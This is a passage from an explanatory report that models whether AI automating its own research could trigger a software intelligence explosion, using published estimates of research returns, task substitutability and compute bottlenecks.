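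For four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and it measured research effort by the number of people publishing relevant work. For each field, it started with a wide range of plausible values for r and used the average rate to narrow it. The central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed limits), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The 90% range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates of r for the whole US economy are only about 0.3.

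Forethought adjusted these estimates to make them more relevant to an intelligence explosion. It thought r might be up to twice as high once it counted faster ways of running models and improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps twice as high again once it counted new capabilities. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because a software-driven explosion would have to happen without extra chips. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range extends by a factor of about two on either side of 1.

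Ho and Whitfill more recently estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, using publications to measure research effort. Their central estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either.

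Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on publications. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly that share of research spending. With those weights, total research effort doubled about 1.7 times a year, while training efficiency doubled about 1.6 times, which makes r about 0.96. Tadepalli separates efficiency from the range of tasks AI can do, and his newer estimate of the returns on efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

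### Why r could be higher or lower

The most serious problem with these estimates is that researchers had more computing power each year of the period covered. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from running more or larger experiments.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which research effort follows the Cobb-Douglas model, with computing power contributing two-thirds and labour one-third. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the labour increases research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The effective value of r falls to a third of the original estimate, which puts all their central estimates below 1. The central estimate for language models falls from about 1.9 to 0.6, and the top of its interval falls from 3.21 to 1.07. If labour couldn't replace experiments at all, no value of r would be high enough.

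More computing power can also make algorithms look better. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but small gains when it uses little. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at a small scale. If the same research effort had produced only the slower rate, an r of 1.9 would have fallen to about 0.8. That drop probably exaggerates the problem, because AI companies expected more chips and had little reason to look for algorithms that worked well with few. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different algorithms.

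Measures of labour are poor too. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by work on image recognition, but a count of publications about language leaves out the people who developed it. Leaving people out biases r only if their numbers grew at a different rate from those of the people counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. Including academics in the company-based estimate would therefore lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r. But counting every AI publication would include a lot of work that never helped language models.

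The derivation also assumes that doubling software quality doubles research labour. This is true if A measures inference efficiency, because halving the computing power each AI researcher needs lets a company run twice as many. But the estimates for AI mostly measure training efficiency. A company that can train the same model with half the compute can use the other half to train a better one, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that improvement is equivalent to. Chan, Winter and colleagues assume that the improvement adds labour in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. It could add more than that, since even very many mediocre researchers might not replace one exceptional researcher.

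Inference efficiency may be improving faster than training efficiency. Forethought cites estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months, and that the amount of text they could process per dollar doubled about every 3.6 months. With the same growth in research effort, faster improvement means a higher r. However, the 3.6-month figure includes some savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

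Finally, economists have tested the equation mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion, research labour might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress almost immediately, even though some discoveries have to come before others. The 17-month figure is therefore better as an illustration than as a forecast. Ho and Whitfill suggest getting better evidence through experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress.

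### Fifteen per cent for each point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and ask how much each extra point must add to research. They divide the feedback loop into three parts and multiply the strengths of those parts. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

| Part of the loop | Strength | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
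| Research effort improves algorithms | About 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year |
| Better algorithms raise capability | About 6.5 | Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 ECI points |
| Greater capability adds to research effort | Must exceed about 0.15 | 1 divided by 6.5 |

The 6.5 comes from the relationship between models' training compute and their ECI scores. This estimate relies on the assumption that a given proportional improvement in algorithms raises scores as much as the same proportional increase in training compute.

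The threshold of 0.15 means that a one-point gain must increase research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 along with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies at the time did not show conclusively that AI was making engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

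Even 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit. The survey also measured only people's productivity, but research depends on computing power too. If labour contributes one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency, counting all stages of training and use, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But companies have begun spending much more on running AI coders. If research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year without faster algorithmic progress, the threshold is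 higher than 15%.

### What newer models might change

An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain in research, each would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

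Later surveys don't clearly show a rising return. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold benefit in March 2026 and about a 12-fold benefit by the autumn. At the 29 points a year that METR measured, Anthropic's models would have gained about 15 points in that half year. A threefold increase over 15 points is about 8% per point, close to the earlier average. This comparison is very rough because the surveys may have asked different questions.

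The return also depends on how much of the research AI does. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from a 2023 study, that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of a model. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the effect on all its research is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. At 30% per point, that share would have to be just over half to reach the 15% threshold, and at 15%, even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

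This share is probably rising quickly, judging by OpenAI's hundredfold increase for AI coders. The same one-point gain could add more to research next year than it does now because AI would be doing more of the work. But the 2023 study is old, so a point may now be worth more or fewer extra copies than it was then.

### Capability as a source of research

In all these calculations, greater ability strengthens the feedback loop only by adding to research. A small improvement in choosing experiments could therefore matter more than a gain of several ECI points in mathematics.

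Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the standard equation describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He considers this a rough lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. More copies are not always a good substitute for better ones. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world.

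Spending more on a given model had limited returns in a METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about how soon returns fall. Still, if newer models keep finding improvements after older models stop, greater capability could add research that no number of copies of an older model could supply.

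Rapid progress doesn't by itself show that the loop has passed the threshold. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar condition by comparing how much each improvement adds to later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. In his basic model, extra chips or human effort can speed up progress without changing whether improvements amplify one another. Conversely, a loop that has just passed the threshold may amplify improvements too slowly for anyone to notice. The doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR estimated is therefore compatible with a loop on either side of the threshold. Researchers would have to measure how much each new model adds to research and how quickly further improvements are getting harder to find to tell which side the loop is on.

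## The range of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it can supply

The condition r > 1 treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A thousand students could label data or work through a list of tests much faster than Radford. But if none of them would have had the idea for GPT, another thousand like them probably wouldn't either.

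If one copy of an AI model can't do a task, the other copies may not be able to do it either. People then have to do that task, and the pace of research depends more and more on them.

### How far one task can make up for another

The earlier 100-day project needed coding, judgement and waiting in fixed proportions. Real research is more flexible, since a company that is short of good ideas can test more mediocre ones. Economists describe this flexibility with a constant-elasticity formula. If AI does half of the research tasks and people do the other half, it is:

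R = (½ × a^ρ + ½ × h^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, a is the amount of work that goes into each AI task, and h is the amount that goes into each human task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of the other. Formally, it is the percentage by which a company would change the ratio of two inputs if their relative price changed by 1%.

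Suppose σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. If AI does ten times as much work on its tasks and people do the same amount, output is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the original. This happens to match the gain from making coding ten times faster in the 100-day project. The table shows how much research output grows for other values of σ.

| σ | 10 times the AI work | 100 times the AI work | Unlimited AI work |
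|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.61 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 2.96 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |
| Infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, the tasks are complements, and even unlimited AI work on half of them brings only a limited gain. If σ is infinite, only the total amount of work matters. The claim that enough students could replace Radford relies on this second assumption.

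### Weak links in the economy

This way of thinking about AI comes from research on economic growth. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) applied this observation to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", but could still become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

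*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links and uses a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy. At that value, total output would rise by less than 20% if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a third of the economy and nothing else changed. Computers provide some evidence that σ is below 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%.

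Jones and Tonetti also estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks in that period, even if they had kept improving the machines for tasks already automated. The exact figure is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when. But it illustrates why giving machines more kinds of work can matter more than making them better at the work they already do.

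In their simulations of the future, automation speeds up growth, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that AI has to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates. His example is research, where computers can invert matrices extremely quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

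We may not learn much about AI research from these forecasts. The tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades include rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens. AI research takes place mostly on computers, so it may involve fewer such tasks.

### Capability and efficiency in AI research

Tadepalli applies the constant-elasticity formula to AI research. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research that AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute. Compute here means inference compute. If a company has L human researchers and AI that supplies as much work as X researchers, and AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output is:

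R = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The formula assumes that the company divides work among the tasks in the best way, so people concentrate on what AI can't do. If AI can do so many tasks that it supplies only a little work for each, people help with those tasks too, and R is L + X.

The table applies this to a company with 100 human researchers and a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. It shows how many times more research the company produces than it would without AI.

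| Share of tasks AI can do | AI work worth 400 researchers | AI work worth 4,000 researchers | Unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 5 | 35 | About 370 |
| 99% | 5 | 41 | About 130,000 |

With half the tasks automated and unlimited AI work, the limit is 5.9. This is twice the 2.96 in the earlier table because the human researchers who did the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, doubling the number of people on each.

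Suppose AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks. A company whose AI can do a quarter of the work gains almost nothing by going from 400 AI researchers to 4,000, because its 100 people still have to do the other three-quarters. Research output cannot exceed L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), the limit in the last column. If that limit rises too slowly to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress slows no matter how cheap AI becomes.

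Suppose AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient. If AI does the work of 400 researchers, the company's output peaks at five times the original level once AI can do 80% of the tasks. Learning the remaining tasks doesn't raise output further, because the company still has the equivalent of only 500 researchers, and a workforce of fixed size finds new ideas more and more slowly.

A software-driven explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress. Tadepalli derives the condition from the growth equation behind r, in which the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to R^λ / A^β:

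1. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η%, and with the same chips the amount of AI work rises by η% too.
2. The same 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. This raises the limit on research output by μ/(1 − σ)%.
3. In the long run, research output grows only as fast as the slower of the two, because it can exceed neither the total amount of work nor the limit set by human tasks.
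4. Progress keeps accelerating if λ times the slower rate is greater than β.

Dividing by β gives two returns, and both must be above 1:

- **Efficiency returns:** λη/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.
- **Capability returns:** λμ/((1 − σ)β), the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

In this model, AI never automates every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks quickly enough.

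### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent continuous growth rates, where 0.69 means doubling every year. Efficiency has grown at about 0.92 a year and the number of researchers at leading AI companies at about 0.86, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

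Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none that is longer. The calculation has four steps:

1. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46% of this growth came from better software and the rest from more training compute. An explosion with a fixed stock of chips would have only the software part.
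3. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do. This corresponds to multiplying the horizon's growth rate by 1.31. The share of human tasks therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year.
4. Dividing by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives capability returns of about 3.45, allowing for rounding.

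With these returns, each doubling of research cuts the share of human tasks by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the limit those tasks set about 11-fold. Both conditions are met, but lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would break the efficiency condition and prevent an explosion in the model.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from ranges based on the published evidence. The returns had the following values:

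| Returns | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80% of draws. Too little efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37% of draws, and too little capability alone did so in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate one. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since it depends only on which return is lower.

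Knowing the exact speed of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The central estimate of that speed combines four measurements that disagree widely. The table shows the efficiency returns each measurement implies.

| What improved | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
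| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, apart from cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train an image-recognition model to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training efficiency for language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the cost of running models half the weight because it is the only one of the four that measures inference. But the data come from a small set of open models over a short period, and the leading companies' models could be improving at a different rate.

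### How secure the capability estimate is

The capability returns look comfortably high, but they depend heavily on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. A researcher might need only ten minutes to notice that an experiment measured the wrong thing, yet an AI that can complete a 20-hour programming task can fail to notice it. If the hardest tasks for AI are short ones that need judgement, longer time horizons will not enable AI to automate them.

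The estimate of how much work each doubling of the horizon automates is also fragile. It comes from the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli included every task longer than one hour, the multiplier fell from 1.31 to 0.52, so each doubling automated only about 30% of the remaining work. That alone would lower capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that more of one task can't make up for less of another, would have a similar effect. With both changes, capability returns would be about 0.5. But METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the central estimate to about 4.1 if the other inputs stayed the same.

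In Anthropic's assessment of its own research, the share of work that needed more than high-level human supervision fell from 99% in March 2026 to 74% in August, a rate of about 0.7 a year. This is a rough check on Tadepalli's inputs, which imply a rate of about 2.5 before he removes the effect of growing compute. Using 0.7 instead would reduce capability returns to just under 1.

This comparison covers only five months at one company, and people may supervise work that AI could do alone. Automation may also have been getting faster during those months. Tadepalli could not use Anthropic's data in his estimate because the company published only totals, not the ratings for each category of task. Those ratings would measure capability more directly than time horizons do, and they could show that capability is a bigger obstacle than the simulations suggest.

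### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli's model counts doing the same task better as efficiency, not capability. If a new AI system writes better code for the same cost, the model treats this as the company gaining more AI programmers. This brings back the problem of the students and Radford within each task. The model would treat an AI system that chose research directions far better than any person as equivalent to many ordinary systems, even if no number of ordinary systems could choose as well. It therefore leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, and could underestimate what AI researchers might achieve.

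It also leaves out the compute that companies use for training and experiments, which could make it too optimistic. When Tadepalli counts growth in experimental compute as part of the growth in research inputs, the denominator rises from 0.86 to 1.15, and efficiency returns fall to 0.8. Even this adjustment doesn't show what would happen if AI researchers had to wait for experiments. The results are best read as an account of what AI labour could do if other inputs didn't limit it.

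The growth figures for research staff start in late 2022, while those for the cost of running models cover April 2024 to November 2025. The true efficiency returns would be higher than 1.07 if staff numbers grew more slowly in the later period, and lower if they grew faster.

The model also can't cover the case where AI does all research, because in the model some tasks always remain for humans. In that case, only the efficiency condition would matter.

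### Growth spurts

Tadepalli assumes that each software improvement has the same proportional effect on efficiency and on the share of human tasks AI can do. If those effects weaken, progress can accelerate for a few years and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues expect similar growth spurts when AI improves only some parts of model-building.

If a model depends on two algorithms with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and their compute costs add together, its overall efficiency A is given by:

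1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only A₂. Suppose the algorithm AI can improve initially uses 90 units of compute and the other uses 10, and that each doubling of A₂ takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

| Doubling of A₂ | Months it takes | Total compute needed afterwards | Annual growth in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | – |
| 1st | 12 | 55 | 82% |
| 2nd | 9 | 32.5 | 102% |
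| 3rd | 6.8 | 21.3 | 113% |
| 4th | 5.1 | 15.6 | 107% |
| 5th | 3.8 | 12.8 | 87% |
| 6th | 2.8 | 11.4 | 63% |

Overall progress speeds up for more than two years. It then slows, even though A₂ is improving faster than ever, because the 10 units used by the other algorithm now make up most of the total. Overall efficiency cannot exceed ten times its starting value unless that algorithm improves too.

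The table assumes that improvements to A₂ keep coming faster, which is favorable to AI. In the full loop, AI becomes better at research only when overall efficiency rises. Each successive doubling of A₂ adds less to overall efficiency, so it also adds less to AI's ability to find the next doubling.

Cunningham and colleagues express this by adding a term to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The term measures how the effect of A₂ on overall efficiency changes as A₂ rises, and it is zero if the effect stays constant. In this example, the term approaches −1 while AI's contribution to further improvements approaches zero. Acceleration could then continue only if each 1% rise in A₂ directly made further improvements to A₂ more than 2% larger. In most industries, however, past progress makes new improvements harder to find.

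Their examples of improvements that need few resources to test are making models run faster and getting better results from models that are already trained. New model architectures need many resources to test. If most of the recent acceleration came from improvements that need few resources to test, it could be temporary. Companies could check where the acceleration came from by recording which kinds of algorithms AI is improving.

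### Automation that outruns the remaining tasks

A growth spurt can continue if AI learns to improve the slow component before that component dominates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. If AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, a simple simulation based on recent AI progress reaches infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

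*Bridging Distant Ideas* presents this as a contrast with Jones and Tonetti's work, but their simulation also ends in an explosion when machines improve as fast as computers have, provided no task is permanently closed to them. The models differ mainly in how fast tasks are automated. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines at first take over either 1.7% or 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Tadepalli's central estimates imply that better software alone takes over about 69% of the remaining AI research tasks each year.

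The speed of automation matters a great deal even if tasks are strong complements. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, automating 4% of the remaining tasks each year raises the limit set by human work by about 6% a year, while automating 69% each year raises it more than fivefold a year. Rapid automation can therefore make up for weak links, but only if AI labour also becomes more plentiful and the pace of automation doesn't drop when only the hardest tasks remain.

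If people always had to do some of the research, acceleration would eventually stop, but AI might still compress years of progress into months. Suppose AI could never do 5% of the tasks, and all the human researchers moved to those tasks. With unlimited AI work on the rest, research output could rise about 70-fold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.3, or about 2,200-fold if it were 0.61.

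## Computing power, experiments and time

An AI company with unlimited research labour could still lack the chips to test its researchers' ideas, or have to wait months for a training run to finish. Computing power or time, rather than any capability, would then be the binding constraint on an intelligence explosion.

### Why AI research needs experiments

Researchers can't reliably predict how well a new training method will work, so they have to try it, usually more than once, because a change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI says experiments often take a lot of compute partly because researchers need to test whether algorithms scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it also takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

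Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models already use most of the research compute at the companies that Denain and Wu studied. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's yearly spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders could skip many experiments by copying what worked. MiniMax used a larger share of its compute on final training runs than OpenAI did, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

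Automation would make experiments much scarcer relative to researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

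If 20 million researchers shared $9 billion of computing a year, each would get $450. That would rent one chip for about 200 hours at $2.25 an hour, the middle of the range Denain and Wu assume. The same budget would give 3,000 human researchers $3 million each.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Researchers were using coding agents more and also had more compute, so the record doesn't show whether coding work or compute had been limiting the number of experiments.

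### Whether labour can replace experiments

A shortage of experiments matters less if extra thought can make up for it, for example by designing one experiment to answer what would otherwise take two. In the constant-elasticity formula, this depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that a fixed stock of chips sets no upper limit on research.

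*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The paper measures how much the ratio of compute to staff rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

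The estimate of σ depended on what counted as an input. When the input was all research compute, σ was 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. When the input was the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest training run, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

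A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Since 100 is 10², σ is 2.

Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. An experiment at 1% of that size uses 100 times as much compute as before, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. Each researcher still runs the same number of these experiments, so the company hasn't replaced any of them with labour despite the higher relative cost, and σ is 0.

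If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is the same as r > 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

More efficient algorithms don't necessarily remove the limit that compute places on experiments. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute for experiments and uses another 1,000 for its largest training run. An experiment at 1% of that size takes 10 units, so the company can run 100 of them. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same experiments take 1 unit each, and the company can run 1,000. But it will probably use the better algorithms to train a more capable model with the full 1,000 units. An experiment at 1% of that size still takes 10 units,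 so the company can run only 100.

The dispute is therefore about which experiments remain useful. If older experiments that need less compute are still useful, better software increases both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the condition is again r > 1. If only experiments near the size of the largest training run are useful, compute could stop the acceleration.

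The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of large experiments each company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the crucial value of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

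### The thirtyfold ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how fast progress could become if labour and compute are complements. It gives them equal weight, sets today's amount of each to 1, and keeps compute fixed. When the formula's parameter ρ is −0.2, the pace of software progress is:

Y = (½ + ½ × L^−0.2)^−5

Here L is research labour and Y is the pace of progress compared with today's. As L grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero and Y approaches (½)^−5, which is 32. Unlimited research labour would therefore speed up progress by a factor of at most about 30. The table shows how the pace changes with other values of ρ.

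| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

Economists' estimates of ρ for labour and physical capital elsewhere in the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. The value of −0.4 comes from American manufacturing.

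At 30 times today's pace, a year of progress would take 12 days. But the pace would soon fall if compute stayed fixed and ideas kept getting harder to find. Software quality now doubles about every 4.5 months. If each doubling halved the pace, which is close to the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, then with unlimited labour the first doubling would take about four days and the second about nine. After five doublings, progress would be back to today's pace.

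Those five doublings would take a little over four months instead of almost two years. This burst of progress would be dramatic but not self-sustaining. It would last longer if better software also reduced the computing power needed for useful experiments.

### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would not block an explosion in its early stages. One reason is that economists usually estimate ρ from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it many thousandfold.

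Most of these estimates also cover only a short period. Over longer periods, ρ seems closer to 0, perhaps because businesses need time to learn to use extra workers well. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

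These are good reasons to distrust the numbers from other industries, but they don't establish a value for AI research. Forethought also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low, because with abundant labour a company could improve every part of its software, design better experiments and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. It considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

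A commenter on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argued from the history of AI instead. Compute for experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of people doing frontier research has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the bottleneck and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but that share is growing.

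Forethought's author agreed that this counts against the simple formula. Another commenter pointed out that compute has also become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher unless compute and researchers were perfect complements.

The historical argument is weaker if the important input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run, because that number hasn't grown by orders of magnitude. Forethought argues that it has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, and that algorithms kept improving anyway.

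A critic replied that each company may still run as many large experiments as it used to. If it spends $100 million on a training run instead of $1 million, it can also spend $50 million on 500 experiments, each 0.1% the size of the training run. Forethought's author thinks training runs have outgrown the companies' own compute too, but isn't confident. Yearly records of how companies divide their compute would help resolve this.

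The first commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. In that case, it would be surprising if staff faster and better than OpenAI's by a similar margin sped up progress only a little.

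A believer in the ceiling could answer that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, whereas OpenAI's researchers already want more chips. Forethought's author offers this answer but doubts it, because even the aliens could use spare chips to search automatically through many model designs.

In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that AI progress depended too heavily on growing compute to become self-sustaining, and that companies short of chips would not give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of them. OpenAI has since moved far more of its research compute to AI coders, so companies do seem willing to give chips to automated work. But the first argument remains untested, because researchers have never had to improve frontier AI for long with a fixed stock of chips.

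Forethought tentatively puts the chance of a software-driven explosion at 10–40% after accounting for limits on compute. It defines such an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. A thousandfold rise would not qualify, although it would equal nearly four years of software progress at today's pace.

### Learning more from each experiment

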